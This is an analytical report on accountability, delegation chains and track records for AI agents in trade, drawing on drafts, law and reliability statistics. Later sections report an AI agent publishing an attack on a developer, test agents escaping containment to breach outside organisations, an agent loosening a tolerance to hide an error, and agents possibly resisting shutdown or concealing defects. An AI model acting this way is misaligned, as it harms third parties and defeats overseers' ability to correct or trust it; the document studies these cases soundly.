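The paper observes that a username or an API key (a password for programs) can seem to represent a person but is easy to steal, share or make up. Its solution starts with a biometric check that the principal is a real and unique human. A chip in that person's device holds keys that never leave the hardware, so an approval can be traced to the device. Finally, software compares each of the agent's actions with what the person authorised, blocks those that go beyond it, and issues a signed receipt for the rest.

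This would make it harder for one person to pose as many. But the paper proposes that the biometric check preserve privacy, and in one version the check proves that a unique human exists without revealing who it is. A buyer whose parts never arrive would know that some human authorised the sale, but not whom to take to court. That person would be an accountable party only if somebody could disclose the name when a forum asked for it.

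The other version uses the face or fingerprint reader built into a phone. This ties an approval to a device, but the phone checks a scan only against those enrolled on it, so it cannot detect whether the same person has enrolled on other phones. On its own, this version therefore does not establish the uniqueness that the paper requires.

Tracing the $20,000 order to a human root may also identify the wrong party. The company sells the parts and receives the money, and it will still exist after the sales manager has left. The buyer can bring a claim against the company without finding out which employee made the mistake.

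Blackburn and colleagues put the organisation at the top of the delegation chain. Their system keeps a dated record of who may act for the company, in what role, up to what amount and with whose approval. They describe an agent as "a subject of authority, not a source of it", meaning that it can exercise the authority it has received but cannot create any. They are executives of ChainIT, which offers the system, so they have a commercial interest in this design, but it resembles the way companies already delegate authority to their staff.

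The best argument for requiring a human at the root of the chain is that a fraudster can set up a company with no assets and abandon it after one sale. Tracing the chain to a director would help an investigation, but limited liability usually protects directors from paying the company's debts. A buyer worried about an empty company needs to check its assets or ask for a deposit. For an established supplier, the company is the better root, as long as the record also names the officer who signed for it. For an agent that runs errands for a private individual, the root has to be that individual.

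### Tying the root key to a legal person

A public key is only a number, so someone has to verify that it belongs to the supplier. An issuer can start by looking the company up in the official register. It must then confirm that the person applying is an officer or has permission to represent the company. If it skips this step, a fraudster can attach a new key to a real company's registration number.

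The applicant then signs a random number with the private key to prove that it controls the key. The issuer can then sign a credential that binds the company's registration to the matching public key. In ChainIT's design, a company's identity record may refer to its registration, ownership, officers and authorised representatives.

These facts change when officers resign or companies dissolve, so Blackburn and colleagues check the evidence each time someone relies on it, not only when the company joins. The key will also change, since organisations should replace keys regularly. King and colleagues recommend that an agent's identifier stay the same when this happens and be linkable to an accountable owner or operator.

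Some systems never link an agent to anyone who answers for it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data, relied on a registration method that lets any program sign itself up and receive credentials. South warns that this produces large numbers of anonymous clients not tied to a real developer or organisation. These clients can authenticate every time they connect, but nobody knows who is responsible for them.

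The buyer also needs a reason to accept the supplier's root key. It may have received the key with an earlier contract, or the marketplace may keep a list of members it has verified. On the open internet, agents have no widely trusted issuer.

Showing a chain to strangers reduces privacy. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If every service receives the same identifier, someone could link these details to the person. Flanagan notes that an agent can often prove its authority without revealing who granted it. The supplier could therefore hide the sales manager's name from the buyer and still show that the company authorised the sale, but a private individual at the root of a chain has no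 company to name instead.

### Cancelling an agent's authority

A grant expires on a date set in advance, but the supplier might need to revoke it sooner because the sales manager has resigned, an attacker has stolen a key or the agent has started accepting orders at a loss. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" for agents that delegate to other agents.

Part of the difficulty is that relying parties don't learn of a cancellation immediately. They often save a grant's last known status so that they don't have to check it for every request. King and colleagues suggest refreshing the saved status every few minutes where security matters most and every hour where the risk is lower.

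Suppose the manager cancels the sub-agent's authority at noon, and the sub-agent's customers last refreshed their records at 11:55. If they refresh hourly, they will keep accepting its signature until 12:55. A sub-agent that closes one $5,000 order a minute could take another 55 orders in that time, worth $275,000. If customers refreshed every five minutes, they would learn of the cancellation almost at once, but they would have to check the sub-agent's status twelve times as often.

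Delegation makes this worse. If the manager cancels the agent's grant, the sub-agent should lose its authority too. A buyer can discover the cancellation by checking the current status of every link, but not from the signatures in an offline token. The manager also can't warn the sub-agent's customers without knowing that the sub-agent exists.

Short expiry times limit the damage, and King and colleagues recommend access tokens that last minutes to hours. An agent that spends three weeks negotiating a supply contract will need access for longer than that, so a server has to renew its tokens automatically. The server should check at each renewal that the agent still has permission. But if its records don't show that the sales manager resigned, it will keep renewing the agent's authority, and the short expiry time won't limit the damage.

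South suggests limiting the number of actions as well as the time. If the sub-agent's token allows only three more orders of $5,000, the supplier can lose control of at most $15,000 in sales, however slowly the cancellation spreads. The limit requires a shared count, though, because three buyers who cannot see one another's orders might each accept the token's last use.

Another approach is to send out cancellations instead of waiting for relying parties to ask. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets services notify one another of security events in near real time. It helps only with services that support it, which may not include a buyer dealing with the supplier's agent for the first time. Revoking the agent's tokens leaves its registration in place, so South recommends deleting the identity once the supplier no longer needs the agent.

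### Where the standards stand in late 2026

An organisation can already manage its own agents with published standards. South finds that current OAuth methods work well when one organisation controls all the systems and the user is present. They fall short when an agent works across organisations or keeps running long after the user has left. Both conditions apply when the buyer and the supplier's agent meet.

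Most attempts to close this gap are Internet-Drafts, like the document that describes NBTP. An individual Internet-Draft is a proposal, not an adopted standard. For example, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026) proposes that the platform hosting an agent vouch for it to outside services. Its authors include people at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it still carries the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) notice that it is "not endorsed by the IETF" and has "no formal standing".

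The documents by Sharif, King and colleagues, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz are individual drafts too. Drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew or replace them, and the version by King and colleagues expired on 16 September 2026. The checks they describe make sense technically, but the buyer can't assume that a supplier's agent will support them.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. Kasselman and colleagues come from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. By September, the IETF working group on workload identity, known as WIMSE, had adopted the text as a draft, which gives it some standing. The group may still change it substantially, and it is not yet a standard.

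The IETF's OAuth group took up the subject of agents that act for users when it revised its charter in June 2026, according to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another draft. By then, several dozen individual drafts dealt with some part of agent identity or delegation. No existing standard provided a portable record of which agent had used whose authority for which action, so the signed receipt in the buyer's last check has no common format. The group's charter now lists "Complex Delegation" among its topics, as shown on the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* page. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) cautions that a proposal does not become a standard just because the group discusses it.

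*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two unrelated proposals that are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has been developing its own guidance in a series of blog posts, the second of which is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

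Governments increasingly support traceable identity, the principle that it should be possible to establish which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. Under Singapore's guidance, organisations should track individual agents and establish who is accountable for each. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer and certificates.

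Practice is far behind. In April 2026, Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools and data. He found that 99.4 per cent had no cryptographic way to verify identity, so an agent connecting to one of those servers could not begin the first check.

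## The argument that behaviour cannot establish initial accountability

Three arguments are meant to show that when a supplier's agent cannot present a delegation chain, no track record, however good, can do the same job for the buyer. They rest on different premises, and two of them prove less than they seem to.

### The argument from time

1. A track record consists of things the agent has already done.
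2. At first contact, an agent has not done anything yet.
3. Initial accountability has to exist at first contact.
4. Therefore a track record cannot supply initial accountability.

"First contact" has two meanings in this argument. An agent has no past behaviour only when it first deals with anyone. Initial accountability concerns its first act towards a particular buyer, and by then it may have filled 50 orders for others. The argument therefore covers only an agent's first deal with anyone.

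Even a new agent may have a limited record of behaviour, because a developer can test it before release, as AgentTrust does with generated requests.

The modest point that remains is that someone must decide how to treat newcomers without a trading history to go on. The beta formula's starting score of 0.5 and EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers are both such decisions, and *AgentValve* (2026), a design for payments in AI markets, needs one too. Although anyone may join these markets, newcomers start through a "TrustRoot", a party that the market accepted beforehand. A TrustRoot gives a new seller its first incoming trust, and can set aside a limited budget for newcomers when the market opens. A new buyer names a TrustRoot when it makes its first payment, so it can pay a seller with whom it has no earlier link.

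The argument from time also isn't specific to accountability, since it would show equally well that nobody knows how reliable a newcomer is. And it wrongly implies that the problem goes away with experience. After 50 good orders, the buyer has learned a lot about deliveries but may still not know whom to sue.

### The argument from identity

1. Past acts count for or against an agent only if the same agent, or the same operator, performed them.
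2. A list of acts does not reveal who performed them, so something else must connect them to the agent now making an offer.
3. A track record therefore becomes evidence only once some means of identification is in place.
4. Therefore behaviour cannot be what first identifies the agent or the party behind it.

The claim that acts never reveal their author is slightly too strong, because writing style or hours of activity can suggest that one operator runs two accounts. However, a careful operator can disguise both style and hours.

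A bigger weakness of the argument is that a record needs little identification. A single key can connect all 50 past orders, even if nobody knows whose it is. So the argument shows only that a record depends on an identifier, which can exist with no accountable party behind it. An identifier doesn't depend on a record, either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, points out that decentralised identifiers establish identity without establishing reputation.

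What counts as "the same agent" is also unclear for software, because an operator can replace the model and keep the key. *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent*, by id4all, adds that two runs of one agent can reach different decisions because they have accumulated different context. Over a long record, the only constant may be the operator who holds the key, whom the buyer cannot name.

This matters because an operator without a name can leave. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose reputation brings in business. At every point it can either carry on honestly or cheat once, take the money and start again from a worse position. Put simply, honesty pays only if

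(value of the current identity − value of a fresh start) + cost of restarting > gain from cheating

Suppose the supplier's present identity is worth $30,000 in future profit, a fresh start is worth $18,000 and restarting costs $1,000. Cheating and then restarting costs the supplier $13,000, so stealing a $20,000 payment is profitable. If the buyer could find the supplier and recover the $20,000, cheating would cost $33,000 and would no longer be profitable.

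These figures are only illustrative and the model is theoretical, but it explains why a public history on a blockchain does not by itself make anyone answerable. Gatta and colleagues observe that even when the transactions are fully visible, the person behind them can abandon the identity.

### The argument from kind

1. A track record is evidence of how an agent tends to act.
2. Accountability is a relation in which some party has to answer to a forum that can question it and impose consequences.
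3. How an agent tends to act does not settle whether any party stands in that relation.
4. Therefore an agent's track record alone cannot establish accountability, at first contact or at any later time.

The definitions of accountability that *Designing for Accountable Agents* surveys share the core of Bovens's, in which one party owes another an account and can face consequences. The second premise's definition is therefore not just a convenient choice, although scholars disagree about the word. The paper cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. Under the shared core, past performance is what the parties discuss, but it doesn't create the duty to discuss it.

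The survey also describes remedies other than punishment, such as correcting the error, paying compensation and preventing a repeat. For the buyer whose parts never came, these would mean delivering the right parts, refunding the money and fixing the supplier's configuration. They are possible only if somebody owns the parts, has the money and controls the configuration.

A hypothetical case tests the third premise. Two agents have identical records of 48 good outcomes in 50, and both score 0.94. A registered company within the arbitrator's reach runs one of them, and an unknown person runs the other from an account opened under an invented name. The buyer could recover its $20,000 from the company but not from the unknown person, and it could not tell from the records who runs which agent.

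Some records contain evidence about accountability. An entry might show that an arbitrator ordered a named supplier to refund a customer, and that the supplier paid within ten days. This is useful to the next buyer, but it is evidence of how the supplier behaved towards a forum, meaning a body that held it to account. Without the supplier's name and the arbitrator's order, the entry would show only that somebody once chose to return some money.

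*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) seems to take the opposite view. It describes trust and reputation models as the tools for deciding which agent is to blame for a poor collective decision and how much to rely on it afterwards. These models can help with both. If several agents manage a building and the heating fails, good records may show which agent made the mistake and whether to keep using it, but the tenant still needs to know who will pay for the repair.

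### Apparent authority

Courts dealt with a similar problem long before software agents existed, in cases where someone claimed to act for a firm, a customer believed it, and the firm later denied any connection. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of American law, gives the rule in section 2.03. A person has "apparent authority" to bind a firm if the customer reasonably believes that the person acts for it and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning something the firm said or did. The firm need not have given actual permission.

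Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) illustrates the rule with a petrol station. Richard, the owner, allows Paul to sell only petrol, but tells a customer that Paul can help her with anything she needs. If Paul then sells her air fresheners, Richard probably has to honour the sale because of what he told her. Jake, who does not work there, buys a uniform like Paul's online and sells air fresheners to another customer. That customer also reasonably believes that Jake is allowed to sell them, but Richard does not have to honour the sale, because he did nothing to cause that belief.

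A good track record can work like Jake's uniform. Suppose an agent trades under a well-known supplier's name and has filled 50 orders with stock bought elsewhere. A new buyer might reasonably believe that it represents the supplier. If the supplier had no part in creating that belief, it does not have to deliver order 51. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, *4.6 Apparent Agency*, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the equivalent doctrine of ostensible authority also depends on the principal's words or conduct.

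A business cannot always rely on a reasonable belief that someone had authority to sign. In New Jersey Courts' *Justin Gayles et al vs Sky Zone*, a trampoline park tried to enforce a waiver that a third party had signed on behalf of an injured child's parent, arguing that it had reasonably believed the signer had authority. An appeals court examined the Restatement and declined to hold, on the evidence before it, that the doctrine of apparent authority entitled the park to enforce the waiver.

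The law supports the argument from kind only by analogy, because it was written for people. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law, and quotes a 2006 statement to the same effect about computer programs. Firms may still be responsible for their own software. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that apparent authority already covers promises made by a company's customer-service chatbot, even if the chatbot is not a legal person. A company that puts a chatbot on its own website gives customers reason to believe what the chatbot tells them. South and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how courts will treat more autonomous agents.

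Accountability does not always depend on authority. Under section 2.04 of the Restatement, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if no customer was misled about their authority. But this liability comes from the employment relationship, and the employee's past performance plays no part in creating it.

A delegation chain starts with a grant, which is a statement by the principal itself and the kind of evidence that Jake's customer lacked. South and colleagues therefore expect verifiable chains to reduce the need for arguments about apparent authority. A buyer with the supplier's signed grant can show what the supplier permitted, instead of persuading a judge that it was reasonable to believe the agent had authority.

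### An agent with nothing of its own to lose

A long clean record is often a sign that a person has a lot to lose. A broker who has spent thirty years earning a good name could lose a licence and a livelihood by cheating one client. A buyer might mistakenly infer the same about an experienced AI agent.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* explains why that reasoning fails. Engineers can retrain an AI system, take away its tools or shut it down, but the system has no career or professional standing to protect. Changing the system after an incident is therefore only a repair, and lacks the deterrent effect that a sanction can have on a person who knows it would affect their future.

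Being able to foresee consequences doesn't make an agent accountable for them. The paper considers an agent tasked with getting a failed physics simulation to finish. The agent may correctly predict that loosening a numerical tolerance will hide a serious error, and loosen it anyway because its task rewards completion. Similarly, a supplier's agent could predict that a missed delivery will lower its score, yet have nothing to lose when it falls.

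One could try to give agents a lasting stake in their reputation or continued operation. The paper accepts that future systems might develop such an interest, but warns that they would then have a reason to resist shutdown or conceal defects. The paper's argument is conceptual and has not been tested by experiment, though it describes most current agents well enough.

Reputation can still discipline operators, since a damaged score can hurt them, and the paper accepts that liability makes organisations more careful about what they deploy. But a buyer who expects concern for reputation to make an agent behave well is relying on the operator, who may be anonymous and may have other names to trade under.

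### MJ Rathbun and the missing operator

The MJ Rathbun case is a test of the three arguments. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had a public record, but a short one, because OpenClaw, the software that ran it, had come out only about two weeks earlier, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

However, a lack of history was not the main difficulty. The Shamblog describes how the agent submitted its code, published the attack and posted an apology within a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity. Each act added to the agent's record, but none led anyone to come forward.

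The record also had the continuity that the argument from identity requires. One account name linked the agent's acts, even though its operator kept switching between models from different companies. But the name did not lead Shambaugh to a person.

The argument from kind fits the case best. The agent's posts came too quickly for a human to have researched and written them. They also used straight apostrophes, while the operator's later statement used curly ones, which suggested that somebody wrote it in a word processor. From evidence like this, Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent had attacked without direction or approval, and at 5 per cent that a human had been posing as an AI. The behavioural evidence supported a detailed theory of how the attack happened, but it did not establish who was accountable for it.

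The operator's anonymous statement did not settle that either, since Shambaugh had no way to verify it. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes its conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. That may have been a consequence of the attack, but no forum had imposed it.

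The case does not prove that nobody could have found the operator, because a court might have obtained a name from one of the companies whose models the agent used. If it could have, an accountable party existed all along.

### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the European Commission's response.

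The Commission knew which companies to question. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Its AI Office had judged the documents the companies had already volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened formal investigations. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that they could begin in December or be delayed until January. A company that breaks the EU's AI Act can be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

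The companies also have to explain their own choices. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploits, reduced its tendency to refuse such work and relied on containment that failed. Hugging Face reconstructed a log of about 17,600 of the agent's actions, but only OpenAI can explain why it set up the test as it did.

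A forum can know the company and still lack power over it. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts dispute whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. The case shows the benefit of having a known party to question, however that party becomes known, but it is not evidence that delegation chains work. The agents did not present signed grants to their victims, and the public learned of the breaches because the companies disclosed them.

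### Small orders, deposits and investigations

A buyer might reply that it can manage without an accountable party by starting with small transactions. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents that have earned little trust face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, both of which relax as their reputation grows. Few buyers would insist on knowing whom to sue over a $200 order.

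This is a good reply to the claim that every deal needs initial accountability, but a small order only reduces what the buyer can lose. If a $200 order offers the same proportional gain as the $20,000 one, the buyer gains $20 when the parts arrive and loses $200 when they do not. With a newcomer's score of 0.5, the order costs the buyer $90 on average. That may be worth paying to find a good supplier, but it buys information about deliveries, and the buyer still has no better claim on anybody.

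In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a better and longer record attracts more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. A supplier that behaved well for fifty orders of $200 can steal a hundred times as much from its first $20,000 payment as it could from any of those orders.

A deposit addresses the problem more directly. If the supplier has placed $20,000 with the marketplace, the buyer can get its money back without learning the supplier's name, so protecting a buyer doesn't require a named party.

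A deposit is still not behaviour, since somebody has to put up the money before the agent acts. It also replaces only part of accountability. If the missing parts halt a production line at a cost of $30,000, the deposit does not cover that loss, and nobody has to explain what went wrong. Someone must also judge whether the parts arrived, because a program that can check the proof of a finished computation cannot inspect a crate of bearings. Larger deposits also make honest trade more expensive, as Gatta and colleagues point out.

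*The Agent Economy* proposes that an agent without money should put up its reputation as collateral, and lose standing if it defaults. This might discourage cheating, but it would not compensate anyone, because a buyer cannot sell the agent's damaged reputation to recover a loss, as a bank can sell a repossessed house.

Another reply is that investigators can trace the operator afterwards. They sometimes can, but if they were certain to succeed, the operator would count as findable from the start. Shambaugh found clues to the location and demographic of Rathbun's operator and kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

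Tracing the operator may well fail, though, and good security practice can make it harder because systems replace credentials quickly. id4all describes an incident discovered two weeks late, when the token in the log no longer exists and the agent instance has been replaced. Delegation chains have the same weakness unless someone preserves the signed grants. A buyer who pays in advance therefore has only a chance of finding the operator, and that chance is probably lowest when the operator planned to cheat and took care to hide.

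### Repeated dealings that a principal accepts

The most serious challenge comes from the law, because past dealings can bind a principal. Suppose the supplier has capped its sub-agent at $5,000 an order, but for six months the sub-agent accepts orders of $20,000. Each time, the supplier ships the parts and banks the payment. The supplier then refuses to honour the next order, citing the cap.

A court could well treat the shipments as the supplier's own signal that the sub-agent had authority. Even if it did not, section 2.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement might help the buyer. Under that section, a person can be liable for staying silent if they know that others mistakenly believe a deal is being made on that person's behalf and may act on that belief. The buyer must have justifiably relied on the belief and been left worse off as a result.

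Section 2.06 extends a similar rule to a principal whose existence the buyer does not suspect. The principal can be liable if it knew of the agent's conduct and took no reasonable steps to warn people whom the conduct might mislead. An obligation can therefore exist before the buyer learns who owes it, but the buyer must still find that party to enforce it.

Under section 3.11, authority can also appear to last after the principal has ended it, for as long as a customer can reasonably believe that the agent still has permission. In the case of the former contractor who kept a withdrawn sales agent running, a customer might have a claim against the firm if the firm had once introduced them to the agent and never announced the withdrawal. A new customer who had seen only the agent's excellent deliveries would not have that claim.

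This assumes that courts will apply the same principles to software. If they do, the claim that past conduct can never create accountability is false. Six months of shipments could bind the supplier, and might help a later buyer who had learned of them before placing its first order. But in each case the accountability comes from the principal's own conduct, or from its silence when it should have spoken. If the sub-agent had obtained the parts elsewhere without the supplier's knowledge, its deliveries could have been just as punctual, but the supplier would have owed nothing.

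### The regress objection

Defenders of behaviour-based trust can reply that delegation chains also depend on observed behaviour, but at a point where the buyer is less likely to notice it. A delegation chain ends at a root that the buyer accepts without further proof. Another chain might justify trusting that root, but it would have a root too. Eventually the buyer must accept somebody for a different reason, usually experience. It trusts the company register because the register has been accurate, and the arbitrator because suppliers that lost their cases have paid.

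The objection is largely right about evidence. A new marketplace that promised arbitration but had never decided a case would reassure few buyers. id4all describes banks' "Know Your Customer" identity checks as establishing a customer's legal identity before a transaction, so that regulators have someone to pursue afterwards. These checks, too, are useful to a relying party only if it has reason to think that the bank performs them properly.

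The buyer's belief that the supplier must answer may well rest on the arbitrator's record. However, the supplier's obligation rests on the marketplace terms that it signed, and it would have had the same obligation on the arbitrator's first day in office, before the arbitrator had any record. The regress therefore refutes the claim that delegation chains make behavioural evidence unnecessary, but it does not refute the argument from kind, because that argument concerns what makes a party answerable.

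A delegation chain also changes whose behaviour the buyer has to judge. If an agent's own record is short or missing, the buyer can rely on the records of a few long-lived institutions. Thousands of businesses use the same company register, so its errors are likely to come to light, and it cannot easily reappear under a new name. The supplier's agent, by contrast, may have only fifty past orders and an operator who can quickly open another account. How well the chain works depends on the institutions. A careless issuer at the root would be worse than none, because buyers would be less careful.

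### What behaviour alone can and cannot do

The argument still supports the conclusion that an agent's behaviour alone does not identify or bind anyone. There may well be an accountable party if a company has accepted the deals, someone has signed marketplace terms, or an investigation has succeeded, but each of these adds a fact about somebody other than the agent.

Behavioural evidence can still help a buyer who meets a stranger, even if it cannot establish initial accountability. A record of past behaviour helps the buyer avoid a failure, which is sometimes more useful than being able to hold someone accountable after one.

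Compare two offers for the $20,000 order, on which the buyer gains $2,000 if the parts arrive. One comes from an anonymous agent with a score of 0.94, and the buyer would recover nothing if it failed. On average, the order is worth

0.94 × $2,000 − 0.06 × $20,000 = $680

The other offer comes from a newcomer with a score of 0.5, whose supplier answers to an arbitrator. Suppose the buyer would recover 80 per cent of its money after a failure, so that it would lose only $4,000. The order is then worth

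0.5 × $2,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = −$1,000

On these figures the buyer should choose the anonymous agent. The newcomer would be the better choice only if the buyer expected to recover at least about 97 per cent of its money.

The comparison depends heavily on the newcomer's default score of 0.5. If the supplier took more care because it might face the arbitrator, and this raised the chance of delivery to 0.9, the newcomer's offer would be worth $1,400, about twice as much as the anonymous agent's.

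## What a true record leaves unknown

The anonymous agent's score of 0.94 came from 50 past orders. Somebody may have faked such a record, but even if it is accurate and complete, how much the buyer can infer from it depends on how many orders it covers and on whether the next order and the agent that fills it resemble those in the record.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has filled *n* orders without a failure. Assume that it fails each order with the same probability *p* and that the outcome of one order has no bearing on the next. The probability of *n* clean orders in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

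(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). After 500 orders without a failure, a failure rate of 0.6 per cent is therefore still possible.

The number of clean orders a buyer needs depends on how much it could lose. The figures in the table are for a buyer that gains $2,000 if the order succeeds.

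| Loss if the order fails | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean orders needed | Time at 50 orders a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 9.1% | 32 | Under a week |
| $50,000 (production stops) | 3.8% | 77 | About 11 days |
| $20 million | 0.01% | 30,000 | Over 11 years |
| $2 billion | One in a million | 3 million | Over 1,100 years |

For an ordinary order of machine parts, a short clean record is enough, but failures raise the bound quickly. With 48 good outcomes in 50, the buyer's best estimate of the failure rate is only 6 per cent, but a rate of 12 per cent is still possible, and that is more than the buyer can accept. A buyer that can absorb an occasional $20,000 loss can go by the estimate, but one that such a loss would bankrupt should use the bound.

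The bound does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being lower, because that would be a Bayesian statement, which needs a starting belief about the rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings". Here the numbers agree, because the beta formula's starting assumption also gives a bound of about 0.6 per cent after 500 clean orders.

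A buyer that searches for a spotless record can also be misled. If 100 agents each fail on 0.6 per cent of orders, about five of them will by luck complete 500 orders without a failure. All five records are accurate, but the buyer can't use them to distinguish these agents from better ones.

### Very reliable software

Even a good record supports confident predictions only a short way ahead. Under the beta formula's assumptions, the probability that the next *m* orders will all succeed after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 500 clean orders, the next one has a 99.8 per cent chance of success, but the chance that the next 500 will all succeed is only about 50 per cent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds the same pattern with more cautious starting assumptions. As the number of future tasks grows, confidence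 that all of them will succeed falls towards the probability that the software contains no faults.

Aviation has faced this problem. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, whereas there might be about 1,000 test flights before certification. It proposes that the initial evidence need cover only the first six months of service with a small fleet. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger fleet.

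This works partly because the certifiers start with evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software, which gives them some confidence that it has no faults. A buyer has no such evidence about a stranger's agent, and a large language model is too complicated for anyone to assume it is free of faults. The buyer can still extend trust in stages, but must base each stage almost entirely on the agent's record.

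### Orders that differ from one another

The rule of three counts every order as a separate trial. If a single customer reorders the same bearings every week, the agent may be repeating one easy task. In the extreme case, where every outcome copies the first, 500 clean orders provide no more evidence than one, which excludes only failure rates above 95 per cent.

Clean tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. In examples in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), a cautious assessor's confidence rises with the first clean tests, peaks and then falls towards zero. This is probably because a very long clean run starts to look more like a sign that the outcomes depend on one another than a sign of a low failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability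 using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that clean tests do not undermine confidence in this way if the software might be perfect. Its example is a reactor protection system simple enough for that to be believable.

A change in stakes causes more trouble for the buyer. Suppose all 500 past orders were for $200 each, and the supplier shipped them from one warehouse. A $20,000 order also needs stock from a second warehouse, for which the agent has the wrong figures. All 500 entries in the record are accurate, but none of those orders tested the step that is about to fail.

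The supplier's motives can also change with the stakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws on earlier work that separates an AI system's ability to do something from its propensity, or tendency, to do it. Similarly, a supplier that ships 500 small parcels shows that it can ship parts, but this is weak evidence about whether it will ship them when it is short of cash and could keep $20,000 instead.

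The obvious reply is to count only similar orders. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in autonomous driving, estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, similarly extend EigenTrust to track agents' reputations by topic. They argue that a single global score lets an agent exploit a reputation earned in one field when it works in another.

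This stops the buyer from treating small orders as evidence about large ones, but it leaves much less evidence. If only ten of the 500 orders were worth more than $15,000, and all ten went well, the failure rate for large orders could still be as high as 26 per cent. The buyer must also decide what "similar" means. Matching orders by product, season and destination as well as price might leave no earlier orders to count.

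Staged trials can fill some of the gaps. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), assessors re-enact a traffic situation 1,000 times on a test track because it is rare on real roads. A marketplace could likewise send the supplier's agent 1,000 simulated orders for $20,000. These orders might well expose the error in the warehouse figures, but they could not show whether the supplier would keep a real payment.

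### A changed agent under the same name

An operator can edit an agent's instructions, connect it to new tools or replace its model, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, without changing the agent's name or key. If the supplier adds just one instruction, to accept orders before checking the stock, an agent with a record of 500 clean orders could start to fail that afternoon, even with the same model.

The buyer could reset the record after each change. If 480 of the clean orders came before a new model and 20 after it, only the 20 count, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.6 to 14 per cent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats data from earlier versions of machine-learning software as probably unusable as evidence for a later version, because people cannot explain well enough how the models work.

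However, a full reset may discard too much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how far an autonomous vehicle's safe record from autumn and winter can support claims about spring and summer. If the assessor has good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse, the old record can reduce how much new evidence is needed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar work on changes to the vehicle itself. The supplier might have good reason to judge its new model no worse, for instance after running both models on the same orders, but the buyer usually has only the supplier's word for it.

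Resetting also penalises maintenance. A supplier that fills 50 orders a week and updates its agent every week would never have more than 50 clean orders on record, so the bound would never fall below about 6 per cent. The supplier would have a reason to put off security fixes.

A forgetting factor can be used without knowing when the agent changed, but it discards good evidence about agents that haven't changed and reacts slowly to those that have. With a factor of 0.9 and a long record, the old version's orders still account for about 35 per cent of the weight after ten orders with the new version.

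### Identifying a model from its answers

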